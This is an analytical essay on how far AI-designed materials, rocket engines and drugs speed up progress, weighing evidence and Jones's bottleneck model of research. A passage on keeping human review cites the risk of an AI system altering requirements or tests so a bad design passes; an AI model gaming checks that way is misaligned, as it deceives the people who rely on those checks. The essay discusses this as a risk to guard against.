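A new material is much less useful than a protein binder if nobody knows what the material does. In November 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 should be stable. A crystal counted as stable if calculations showed that it could not lower its energy by turning into other known compounds. Outside laboratories had already made 736 of the structures, which suggests at least some of the predictions were sound.

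Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, examined the predictions as chemists and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. As quoted in The Stack, they objected to calling the compounds materials because nobody had shown that any of the 384,870 compositions in the database had a function. By the same reasoning, the compounds are not yet artefacts. A list of atoms and their positions is also an incomplete design if no chemist knows how to make the crystal. Cheetham and Seshadri thought AI had a bright future in the field but that Google's researchers should have built in more knowledge of chemistry.

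The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses AI to choose candidate materials and recipes, and a robot arm to measure, mix and heat the ingredients (Helix, 2026). In 2023 its researchers reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new. According to 404 Media, the two critiques together suggested that the researchers had oversold both GNoME and the A-Lab.

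Both critiques are more than two years old, but Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that scarce data and the difficulty of synthesis still limit what AI can do for materials unless researchers combine it with chemical knowledge. GNoME's database may yet contain something valuable. A chemist seeking a better battery material could start with it and discard most of the candidates by calculation. So far, though, the number of predictions mainly reflects how fast the computer can make them.

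### LEAP 71's rocket engines

Rocket engines are closer to the machines that Eremenko and Bezos have in mind. Noyron, a program from the Dubai engineering company LEAP 71, turns performance requirements into an engine design ready for a metal 3D printer. The company calls it AI. Noyron works from physics and engineering rules in its code, so it relies more on human engineers' knowledge than a model trained on examples would.

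LEAP 71's first engine burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, about the weight of half a tonne. According to *LEAP 71's AI-Designed Rocket Engine Passes First Hot-Fire Test*, it worked at the first attempt. Airborne Engineering, which owns the British test site, confirms that the engine ran there at that thrust, including a long burn. This confirmation is better evidence than most AI hardware companies can offer, although Airborne Engineering was working for LEAP 71.

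3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company went on to fire two larger, 20-kilonewton methane engines less than three weeks after setting their specifications. One had a conventional bell-shaped nozzle, and the other was an aerospike, in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike. LEAP 71 reported a combustion efficiency above 93% for the bell-nozzle engine, which is respectable but not a record. Davies quotes the company as saying that Noyron's kerosene engines now work the first time and that it is "close to achieving the same" with methane.

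Three weeks is fast, since similar work can take many months in a traditional programme. The tests support the claim that the design was faster, but the printers also save time because they can make complicated cooling channels in one piece. Nobody has published a comparison in which experienced engineers with the same printers designed an engine to the same requirements, so Noyron's contribution can't be separated from the printers'. The tests also don't show that Noyron's engines are better than engines designed by people.

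A much larger engine will be a harder test. In March 2026 Aspire Space (2026) announced that its supplier had manufactured a 200-kilonewton aerospike engine, designed by Noyron, for the upper stage of a planned spacecraft. It is due to be fired later in the year. At a metre tall, it was the largest 3D-printed aerospike, according to the company. Its thrust is slightly lower than that of the engine in the German V-2 rocket, which first flew successfully in 1942. An aerospike is a more unusual design than the V-2's engine, and if this one works and makes a spacecraft lighter, the design could be better as well as quicker to produce.

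### Where the successes cluster

The table compares these cases. "Better" here means better than the stated baseline, which is often weaker than the best alternative available.

| Case | Baseline | Margin | Built and measured | In use | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST5 antenna | One contractor's antenna | 93% efficiency, against 38% | Yes | Flew in 2006 | Cheaper and better |
| Princeton radio chips | Adjusting familiar shapes | Structures in minutes | Yes, by the designers | Research only | Cheaper |
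| Detector layouts | Voyager, retuned | 1.6 to 4.1 times average sensitivity for two targets | No | No | Better in simulation |
| 4×4 matrix method | Strassen's method | 48 multiplications, against 49 | Checked by algebra | Research only | Better |
| Google's scheduling rule | Google's earlier system | 0.7% of computing | Yes, by Google | Yes | Better |
| TPU circuit | Earlier circuit | Not stated | Verified by engineers | In Google's chips, says Dean | Possibly better |
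| Protein binders | Earlier software | 10–100% bind, against about 0.2% | Yes | Research | Cheaper |
| Chai-2 antibodies | Earlier software | 16% bind | Yes, by the company | Research | Cheaper |
| Kemp enzymes | Enzyme improved in the laboratory | 30 reactions a second, against 700 | Yes | Research | Cheaper at most |
| GNoME crystals | Known stable crystals | About 380,000 predictions | A small share | No function shown | Nothing yet |
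| LEAP 71 engines | None published | Under three weeks to ignition | Yes, up to 20 kilonewtons | No | Probably cheaper |

The antenna and the scheduling rule are the clearest cases of a better design that people have put to use. A computer could evaluate both quickly, and both fitted into a larger system that people had designed. The TPU circuit also fits this pattern. Components have an advantage because the engineers of the larger system have already decided what each one must do and how much room it gets.

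Some of this pattern comes from researchers' choices. Novikov and colleagues use AlphaEvolve only on problems that a computer can score, so it could not have succeeded on any other kind. Failed projects also rarely become famous papers. The table therefore can't show how often a search succeeds, even where designs are easy to evaluate.

Proteins are the main counter-example, because no formula can replace testing a binder in a laboratory. Designers succeed because a model trained on known protein structures gives them a quick first check that is right often enough, and because the laboratory can test many designs at once. LEAP 71's engines are a weaker counter-example, since firing one costs far more than running a simulation. The company needed few tests because it relied on rules that engineers had developed over decades.

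GNoME shows that fast evaluation isn't enough to produce useful designs. Krenn and colleagues say a search like theirs needs three things to succeed: a very large number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined goal. GNoME seems to have had all three, but its goal was stability, and buyers of materials want strength, conductivity or some other useful property. AlphaChip had a similar problem, because its evaluator's score poorly predicted a chip's timing.

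The evaluator has to measure what the user wants, which is much easier for a component than for a whole machine. This may explain why the table has no aircraft, car or power station. The detector layouts come closest to a complete machine. A detector has to do one thing extremely well, so the designers could specify the goal exactly, but they still have to find out whether the machine would work.

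### Single steps and repeated gains

The pace of progress depends less on the size of one success than on what happens in the field afterwards. The ST5 antenna was a large step for one mission, but nobody seems to have measured whether spacecraft antennas improved faster after 2006 than before. That would be difficult because missions have different antenna requirements. Radio chips have clearer measures, such as power and bandwidth, but the first measured chips from the Princeton method are recent, and there seems to be no before-and-after comparison for the field.

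Matrix multiplication provides a small natural test of the pace of progress. The number of multiplications used to multiply 4×4 matrices fell to 48 in 2025, after 56 years at 49. The new method did lead to more work, but that work has not lowered the count further. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (March 2026) addresses accuracy and still uses 48 multiplications. Ten months is far too short to tell whether the pace has changed on a problem that had been stuck for half a century.

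Google's scheduling rule also looks like a single step. It keeps saving 0.7% of the company's computing for as long as Google uses it, but it doesn't save another 0.7% each year. If the computing that a company gets for its money improves by 30% a year, a gain of 0.7% puts it ahead by

ln(1.007) / ln(1.30) ≈ 0.027 years

or about ten days. At Google's scale, ten days of progress is worth a lot of money. To double that rate of improvement, AlphaEvolve would have to find a saving of the same size about every ten days. Google has reported several other savings since, but they apply to different parts of its systems, so adding up the percentages would be misleading. It has not published a series showing whether its computing as a whole now improves faster.

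The detector layouts have not changed the sensitivity of any working detector. GNoME greatly increased the number of predicted stable crystals, but nobody has shown that useful new materials now reach the market faster, which would be a better measure. LEAP 71 has raised the thrust of its engines from 5 kilonewtons to 20 and plans to reach 200, but other companies' engines passed 200 long ago. A fairer test would be whether rocket engines in general become lighter, cheaper or more efficient faster than before, and it is too early for Noyron to have affected that.

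Protein binders come closest to a sustained change, because the success rate rose with RFdiffusion and again, at least for some targets, with BindCraft. But the success rate measures how well the design software works, and it can't keep rising for long because it can't exceed 100%. After that, faster progress would have to appear in the proteins themselves, for instance in how tightly they bind or how quickly an enzyme works, measured each year against the best that laboratories can make by other means. That comparison matters because the Kemp enzyme design, though a hundredfold better than those from earlier software, was still well behind an enzyme from 2013.

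## From a finished design to a working product

A manufacturer that has finished designing a jet engine still has years of work to do. It has to build the engine, test it, fix whatever goes wrong, show a regulator that it is safe, and make hundreds or thousands of copies. A drug company with a promising molecule has to test it in animals and then in people, and the tests in people usually take longer than everything before them. AI could therefore make design much faster and leave most of the wait for a new product unchanged.

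### What manufacturers learn after the design is finished

The first prototype is subject to whatever the simulation left out. An engine's parts may fit together on the screen but rub against each other once the engine is hot. Every manufactured part also differs slightly from its drawing, and engineers have to measure real parts to know by how much.

Engineers then test the prototype under conditions whose effects are hard to calculate. In 1970 Rolls-Royce fired a chicken at the carbon-fibre fan blades of its new RB211 engine to imitate a bird strike, and the blades shattered. The company switched to heavier titanium blades, and the cost of developing the engine helped bankrupt it the following year. Engineers can now simulate bird strikes much better, partly because they can check their calculations against decades of such tests.

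A failed test usually leads to a redesign, which can force engineers to repeat tests that the old design had passed. A stronger fan blade may be heavier, so it pulls harder on the disc that holds it and vibrates at different frequencies. Certification adds a check by people who gain nothing if the product passes. An engine manufacturer, for example, has to show them that the casing will hold the pieces if a fan blade breaks off at full speed.

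After that, the factory has to make the thousandth engine to the same standard as the first. In 2023 Pratt & Whitney disclosed that some of its engine discs, though soundly designed, had been made with contaminated metal powder over several years, and airlines had to remove hundreds of engines for inspection. In Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey recalls that delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union visited Henry Ford's factories because what they needed to know was in the tooling, the order of the work and the habits of people on the shop floor, not in any blueprint. Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had world-class engines and software, but it broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold.

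Chips go through similar stages, but more of the checking happens on a computer. Engineers spend much of a chip project on verification, which uses simulation and proof to confirm that the circuit meets its specification. A factory then needs several months to make the first samples on an advanced process. If the samples contain a mistake, the company usually has to buy new masks (the stencils that print the circuit) and wait again.

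### A ten-year programme with faster design

Bezos told Axios that engine makers can need ten years to add 10% more thrust because the work is so complex, not because they are lazy or bad at their jobs. How much faster design would help depends on how much of the ten years design takes. Suppose it takes four, building and testing take another four, and certification and production take two. These shares are assumptions for the sake of the arithmetic. If the stages now take t₁, t₂ and t₃ years and become s₁, s₂ and s₃ times faster, then

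new duration = t₁/s₁ + t₂/s₂ + t₃/s₃

| Change | Design (years) | Building and testing (years) | Certification and production (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 | – |
| Instant design | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 times |
| Design ten times faster, testing twice as fast | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 4.4 | 2.3 times |
| Instant design and instant testing | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 times |

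Bezos's tenfold target would leave one year for the whole process, but certification and production alone take two years in this example. Axios reports that Prometheus wants to improve pre-production work such as prototyping as well as design, but that it isn't trying to automate factories.

In real engine programmes, engineers test some parts while they are still designing others. CFM International launched its LEAP engine (unrelated to the company LEAP 71) in July 2008, first ran a complete one in September 2013 and won certification in November 2015. The engine entered airline service in August 2016. The programme took about five years to reach the first full engine run and another three to reach service. If AI had eliminated all the work before that run, the programme would have been about 2.8 times faster. This is a generous estimate of the gain from faster design, because CFM spent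 part of those five years making and testing components.

Drug development times are better documented and less encouraging. According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to go from the choice of a biological target to approval, and clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years. Even if AI made all the other work instant, the whole process would be only 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. Cancer drugs would gain less, because their trials alone take an average of 10.8 years, according to an estimate in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

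### AI-designed drugs in trials

Medicine has the best evidence of what happens when design gets faster, because drug companies must test their products in a set order and often publish the results. Phase 1 trials test a drug's safety and dose in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials test for signs that it works in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in up to 3,000 patients.

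The best-known AI-designed drug is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to pick a protein called TNIK as the target and then to generate molecules that block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took about 18 months to get from the target to a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company chooses to prepare for human trials. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* (Ramadurai and Banerjee, 2026) puts the usual time at three to five years, so Insilico saved 1.5 to 3.5 years. If the whole process normally takes 12 years and nothing else changes, the drug reaches patients 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast.

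Insilico says it moved even faster with a cancer drug called ISM0387, going from design to candidate in less than 12 months. Khaleej Times' *UAE develops first AI-discovered drug candidate in less than 12 months* (2026) compares this with the ten years or more that conventional development can take, but that longer period includes bringing a treatment to market. Insilico has so far reported results for ISM0387 only from laboratory and animal studies.

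Rentosertib has gone further. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a phase 2a trial in China that randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and patients generally tolerated the drug, with rare side effects that included liver problems. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Ramadurai and Banerjee point out that the rise exceeds the roughly 80 millilitres that patients would notice as a benefit.

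That result is encouraging, but the trial was very small, with about 18 patients in each group. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. If we treat the groups as independent, the difference between them is about 119 millilitres, with an interval from roughly −11 to 249, so chance could explain it. The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive. The researchers asked for longer trials with more varied patients, and Ramadurai and Banerjee expected a phase 3 programme to begin in the second half of 2026.

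By the end of 2023, 24 AI-generated molecules had completed phase 1 trials, and 21 had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. That 88% success rate compares with 40% to 65% for drugs in general. In phase 2, only about 40% succeeded, which is no better than usual, in an even smaller sample. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a plausible explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at producing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, and even a well-made molecule will fail if the idea about the disease is wrong.

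Even the phase 1 advantage may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues' objection that most AI programmes pursue well-established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. If the advantage is real and success rates in later phases stay the same, 1.3 to 2.2 times as many candidates would win approval. About 7.9% of drugs that enter phase 1 are usually approved, and that share would rise to between 11% and 17%. Companies would spend less on failures, but trials would take as long as they do now.

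There is little sign of such a rise yet. *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Koay and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI shortens early discovery by 30% to 70%, but puts the resulting drugs' chance of approval at 8% to 12%, about the same as for other drugs. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) mentions setbacks such as Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS, which failed to get beyond an early trial.

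As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by the Japanese company Takeda. Takeda says the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its application and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports on two phase 3 trials with 1,801 patients in total. Scalp psoriasis cleared or almost cleared in 77% and 74% of patients on zasocitinib, compared with 42% and 30% on Otezla, a drug already on sale. On that measure, zasocitinib is a better design than an established competitor, which no one has shown for rentosertib.

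People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as AI-designed. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it using both physics-based simulation and machine learning. Ramadurai and Banerjee call rentosertib the most advanced AI-designed candidate, which is right only if zasocitinib doesn't count. Either way, Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib in 2022 and will have waited about four years for the FDA's decision.

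China has given conditional approval to Mprosevir, a treatment for mild to moderate COVID-19 that its developers call AI-assisted. Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* reports that the developers began with a library of 49 billion compounds, which laboratory screening cut to just over 100. An AI model narrowed these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active. AI started by choosing among existing molecules, but it also helped to improve the chosen one.

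The developers say they went from discovering the candidate to finishing the trials in three and a half years, less than half the time that trials alone usually take. Testing the drug on mild COVID-19 probably shortened the trials a good deal, because most people recover within days or weeks and researchers can soon tell whether a drug makes a difference.

### Shortening the stages after design

A better designer could shorten testing by making fewer mistakes. Suppose the four years of building and testing in the engine example consist of three rounds of 16 months. A design that works the first time needs only one round. If design is also ten times faster, the programme takes 0.4 + 1.3 + 2 = 3.7 years, a speed-up of 2.7 times. LEAP 71 says its small kerosene rocket engines now work at the first attempt, which is some evidence that this can happen. But a rocket engine only has to run for minutes,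 while an airliner's engine must last many thousands of hours.

Simulation has also made some experiments unnecessary. Biologists often spent years working out the shape of a single protein with X-rays or electron microscopes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids, and its database had more than 214 million predictions by 2024, according to Khairil and colleagues. They also report that often 7% to 20% of the predicted side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain, are in the wrong place. These errors matter when a drug has to fit against the side chains. AlphaFold saves time early in drug discovery, but it can't predict whether a patient will get better, which phase 2 trials test.

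Aviation regulators already accept some calculation in place of testing. American rules require engine makers to run one test in which a fan or compressor blade breaks off at full speed, and another in which a turbine blade does. A manufacturer may replace one of these tests with an analysis if that failure would unbalance the engine less than the other, and if it can show that the analysis is equivalent to the test. If certification by analysis cut the last two years of the engine example to one, on top of the savings above, the programme would take 2.7 years, which is 3.7 times faster than today. Nobody has shown that regulators could safely go that far. Engineers trust these calculations because they have checked them against tests of similar engines. An engine unlike any before it would have no such tests to check against, so the designs that interest Eremenko most would be the hardest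 to certify this way.

Drug regulators have been more cautious. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support the agency's decisions about drugs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for its intended use, and notes that the guidance excludes AI used in early discovery. In December 2025 the FDA qualified its first AI tool for drug trials, which helps pathologists score liver biopsies. Such a tool may speed up the reading of trial results, but replacing patients with a simulation is still only a proposal. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its own AI strategy uncertain.

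Automated laboratories can speed up the work before human trials. According to Ramadurai and Banerjee, these laboratories cut each round of designing, making and testing molecules from months to days or weeks. Iambic Therapeutics works in weekly rounds, and its cancer drug IAM1363 has shown early signs of activity in patients. If a project needs 20 rounds, going from one every two months to one a week saves nearly three years.

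Running tests in parallel does much less to speed up trials in people. A laboratory can run a thousand cell tests at once, but a 12-week trial still takes 12 weeks, and a side effect that appears after a year takes a year to find. With enough money and patients, companies could run more trials at once and test more drugs, but no single drug would arrive sooner. The laboratory's measurements also have to be reliable, as the dispute over the A-Lab's supposedly new compounds showed.

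Companies can also choose products that are easy to test, or design them to be. Chip designers have long added circuits whose only purpose is to help engineers check the finished chip. Doctors can see after 16 weeks whether a patient's skin has cleared, but they may need years to find out whether a cancer drug prolongs life. When designs are otherwise equally good, an AI system could choose the one that takes the least time to test. This wouldn't help much with bridges or reactors, because they need to last for decades.

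### The case for keeping human review

Some of the time spent after design protects people, so removing it could be a mistake even if AI made that possible. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) argue that people should control the process and remain accountable for its results. They expect reviewers to check less carefully as an AI system makes fewer errors, so each remaining error would be more likely to get through. At the software company described earlier, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as AI use grew.

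Göpfert and colleagues also want to keep design separate from checking. A system that can alter the requirements or the test can make a bad design pass, so they would forbid it from altering either. People would also have to notice requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, a system that designs a rain jacket only to keep out water might coat it with toxic "forever chemicals".

Their most demanding principle is that the people responsible for a design must understand it well enough to judge its safety. If regulators applied this strictly, it would rule out some designs that humans could not produce. Sengupta has said that people cannot really understand the radio chips his group's software designed. That hardly matters for a chip in a phone, because engineers can test thousands of copies and a failure is unlikely to hurt anyone. Doctors likewise prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder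 without fully knowing how it works, because trials have shown that it helps.

Both examples depend on cheap copies or large numbers of patients. Nobody could afford to test hundreds of nuclear reactors to destruction, so engineers must rely more on understanding the design. Göpfert and colleagues acknowledge that their principles are theoretical and need empirical research. They also expect testing to become more important if AI leaves people understanding their technology less well. In that case, the designs that people understand least could take the longest to test, and some of the time AI saved in design would be spent proving that the result is safe.

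## How much a field speeds up when design becomes cheap

In the engine example, instant design cut a ten-year programme to six years, making it 1.7 times as fast. That calculation covered only one programme and left out costs. A manufacturer that no longer has to pay for design could build more prototypes or start a second programme alongside the first, so a field may speed up more than any single programme does.

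### Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones offers a way to work out how much a field speeds up. He treats research and development as a large set of tasks, such as designing, building prototypes and testing. People do some of the tasks and machines do the rest. The machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. How fast a field advances depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and the strength of *bottlenecks*, the tasks that limit the overall result no matter how well the others go.

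He writes the speed of progress as

dZ/dt = ζ Z^φ × [∫₀¹ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

and the amount of each task that gets done as

r(j) = m(j) x(j) if a machine does it

r(j) = H l(j) if people do it

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z | The measure the research is meant to improve, such as an engine's efficiency or survival with a heart disease |
| dZ/dt | How fast Z improves |
| ζ | A constant that sets the units |
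| φ | Whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises |
| j | A label for each task, running from 0 to 1 |
| r(j) | How much of task j gets done |
| θ | The strength of bottlenecks, which are stronger the further θ is below zero |
| m(j), x(j) | A machine's productivity at task j, and how much machinery works on it |
| H, l(j) | People's productivity, and how much labour goes into task j |

The expression in square brackets is an average across all the tasks, and θ determines which kind. With θ = 1 it would be the ordinary average, and brilliant work on one task could make up for poor work on another. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so the worst-done tasks count for more. His main example is θ = −1, the harmonic average, which also gives the average speed of a journey. A driver who covers half the distance at 30 km/h and half at 60 averages only 40, because she spends most of her time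 on the slow half. Even if she could cross the other half instantly, she would average only 60.

In the model, a research team has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks in whatever way produces the most progress. Suppose machines account for a share s of the spending and become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do. Jones shows that progress at first speeds up by a factor of

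η = [1 − (1 − λ^(−b)) s]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

With θ = −1, b is one half. As λ grows without limit, λ^(−b) approaches zero and the factor approaches 1/(1 − s)². Jones sets s at one third because labour makes up about two-thirds of research spending in official figures for the United States and other rich countries. Unlimited ability at every task machines already do would then multiply progress by 1/(2/3)² = 2.25. Machines ten times better than today's would multiply it by 1.7, so more than half of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

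Even 2.25 overstates AI's effect, because much of the non-labour spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at them, while the other half stay as they are, only a sixth of the spending is affected. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 1/(5/6)² = 1.44.

AI can also take over tasks from people. If people keep a fraction ρ of the tasks they do now, and machines become unlimitedly good at everything else, the factor for θ = −1 is

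1 / [ρ(1 − s)]²

The table gives results from the same model for machines of limited and unlimited ability. As in Jones's examples, machines do half of the tasks at the start and account for a third of the spending.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times better | Machines 100 times better | Unlimited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
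| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

The last column is an upper limit, since it requires every telescope and test rig to become unlimitedly good along with the AI.

Jones uses a tenfold speed-up as his standard for transformative AI, partly because the industrial revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. AI with unlimited ability would have to take over about 53% of human tasks to produce that speed-up. Machines about ten times better than today's would have to take over about 80%.

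Automating a task speeds up a field only if the machine is cheaper than the person. If the machine costs the same for the same work, the field advances at the same pace as before, even if every task is automated.

### When design costs nothing

Design is one task, or one group of tasks, so the model can also show what happens if only design becomes free. Let d be design's share of research spending. With θ = −1 and the budget divided as well as possible, each task's share of spending equals its share of the total delay, much as each stretch of road accounts for part of the driver's journey time. Free design removes a fraction d of the delay, which speeds up progress by 1/(1 − d). The team can also spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Their funding rises by a factor of 1/(1 − d), and so does the amount of each one that gets done:

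speed-up = 1/(1 − d) × 1/(1 − d) = 1/(1 − d)²

If a company spends $100 million a year on development, $40 million of it on design, then free design would let it spend the full $100 million on work that used to get $60 million. The two factors are 1.67 each, and multiplied together they make progress 2.8 times as fast.

The second factor applies only where spending more makes the work go faster. A company can pay for more test rigs, but it can't pay to shorten a drug trial. Where stages run in sequence and money can't shorten them, the speedup is only 1/(1 − d), where d is now design's share of the time. For d = 0.4, this gives 1.7, as in the engine example.

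| Share taken up by design | Speed-up if money speeds up the other stages | Speed-up if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 |

Free design alone would deliver the tenfold speed-up that Bezos wants only if design accounted for at least 68% of spending, and that assumes money can speed up the other stages. With d = 0.4 and money to spend on those stages, making design ten times cheaper speeds up the field by a factor of 1.9, compared with 2.8 if design were free.

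These shares vary widely between fields, and so does the kind of work left over. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, contrasts drugs and chips, which people have to test physically, with software, where AI can repeat almost every stage thousands of times on a computer. Jones likewise expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. But working on a computer doesn't guarantee large gains, as the gap between the GitHub developers' commits and their releases showed.

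### How strong the bottlenecks are

These figures depend on θ. If design takes 40% of spending and becomes free, progress speeds up 4.6 times with θ = −0.5, 2.8 times with θ = −1 and 2.2 times with θ = −2. As θ approaches zero from below, the speed-up grows without limit.

The main evidence for θ = −1 is *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019), a study of how the citation impact of individual researchers and inventors combines when they work in teams. Jones reports that θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied and about −1 in the median field. If one researcher's papers usually get 10 citations and another's get 90, an ordinary average predicts 50 for their joint paper, while the harmonic average (θ = −1) predicts 18.

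This is good evidence that the weaker member holds back a team, but it is much less clear whether it shows how design and testing combine. The study varied the people on a team, not the abilities of their machines, and it measured citations rather than improvements in engines. Jones acknowledges the first difference and replies that the same method would work for machines. The method might work, but it could give a different number for them.

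He has other reasons to think θ is low. Under Amdahl's law, the speed of a whole computing system is a harmonic average of the speeds of its parts. Many projects also fail completely if one part fails. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) compared this with AI's scores on mathematics exams. An exam takes an ordinary average of the answers, so 98% is an excellent score, but a rocket with 2% of its systems broken won't fly.

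In the same talk, Jones argued from history that vastly better tools have often made surprisingly little difference. Running a regression on a million observations would take an economist a lifetime by hand and takes a statistics program seconds, but economists don't seem to understand the economy ten times faster than they used to. Over about fifty years, the computing that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of around 10^17. By his rough figures, the productivity of the whole economy tripled over the same period, growing about 2.2% a year.

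The example from economics is hard to check, as Jones admits, because nobody has a good measure of progress in economics. It is also hard to tell from history whether a field was slowed by strong bottlenecks or by harder problems. If economists' questions became more difficult while their software improved, progress could have stayed roughly steady even with weak bottlenecks.

A more direct approach would be to run experiments. Jones suggests choosing an outcome, listing the tasks that lead to it, and varying how much of each task gets done. Nobody appears to have done this for jet engines or chillers, so θ = −1 is an informed guess for those fields.

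### What a better design adds

The model treats a brilliant design as equivalent to a large amount of ordinary design, which is a serious limitation when assessing the claim about superhuman design. With θ = −1 and d = 0.4, an AI whose designs were of unlimited quality would speed up progress 2.8 times, exactly as much as an AI that produced ordinary designs at no cost.

But an outstanding design can also reduce the work needed elsewhere. The number of patients needed to show that a drug works falls with the square of its effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. Suppose a field spends 40% of its budget on design, 40% on testing and 20% on everything else. If design becomes free and better designs also cut the cost of testing to a quarter, the model's speed-up rises from 2.8 to 6.3.

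Better designs can also increase the progress from each round of testing. Testing a turbine blade costs about the same whether it improves the engine by 1% or by 10%. If AI made the improvement from each tested design ten times as large, progress would be ten times as fast with no change in testing. Jones's formula rules this out when θ is −1, because the speed-up can't exceed 2.8. Whether anything like it happens in practice depends on how much improvement is physically possible and how well AI can find it. Google's scheduling rule was a small improvement, and the gravitational-wave detectors that might bring far larger ones exist only in simulation.

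Jones also keeps the list of tasks fixed and assumes that people can do every task on it, if slowly. A new artefact may remove a task, as AlphaFold did for some of the laboratory work of finding protein shapes. It may also open up a field with its own measure of progress, as the solar cell did. If machines produce unreachable designs, those designs seem especially likely to have such effects, which a model of progress on one existing measure leaves out.

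New tools can also add tasks to the list. Jones credits the economist Bronwyn Hall, who discussed his paper, with observing that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while the share of important tasks that people do stayed high. He also expects teams to add checks wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and people will have to do some of those checks. An estimate that assumes a fixed list could therefore be too high or too low, and it's hard to say in advance which is more likely for a given field.

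### Whether ideas get harder to find

Everything so far concerns the first effect of a gain in research productivity. Later effects depend on φ, the exponent on Z. In the model, the percentage by which Z grows each year is proportional to Z^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this growth rate falls as Z rises unless research effort keeps growing.

Jones thinks φ is below 1 for the economy as a whole and for computer chips. He cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the think tank Economic Innovation Group (EIG), notes that economic models usually predict more growth from more researchers, but countries have already added a great many researchers.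 EIG thinks barriers to putting ideas into practice will remain even if AI supplies many more ideas.

An example shows how much φ matters. Suppose research effort in a field grows by 2% a year, and each unit of effort adds the same amount to Z however high Z already is, so φ = 0. The field then improves by 2% a year. Now suppose design becomes free, suddenly making research 2.8 times as productive.

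| Time since design became free | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| At once | 5.6% |
| 10 years | 4.2% |
| 20 years | 3.5% |
| 50 years | 2.6% |

The rate falls because a fixed addition is a smaller percentage of a larger Z, and it eventually returns to 2%. By then Z is 2.8 times as high as it would have been, a lead of about 52 years at 2% a year. Most people alive at the start would experience this as a lasting change of pace, but the higher rate would last only if AI kept making research more productive.

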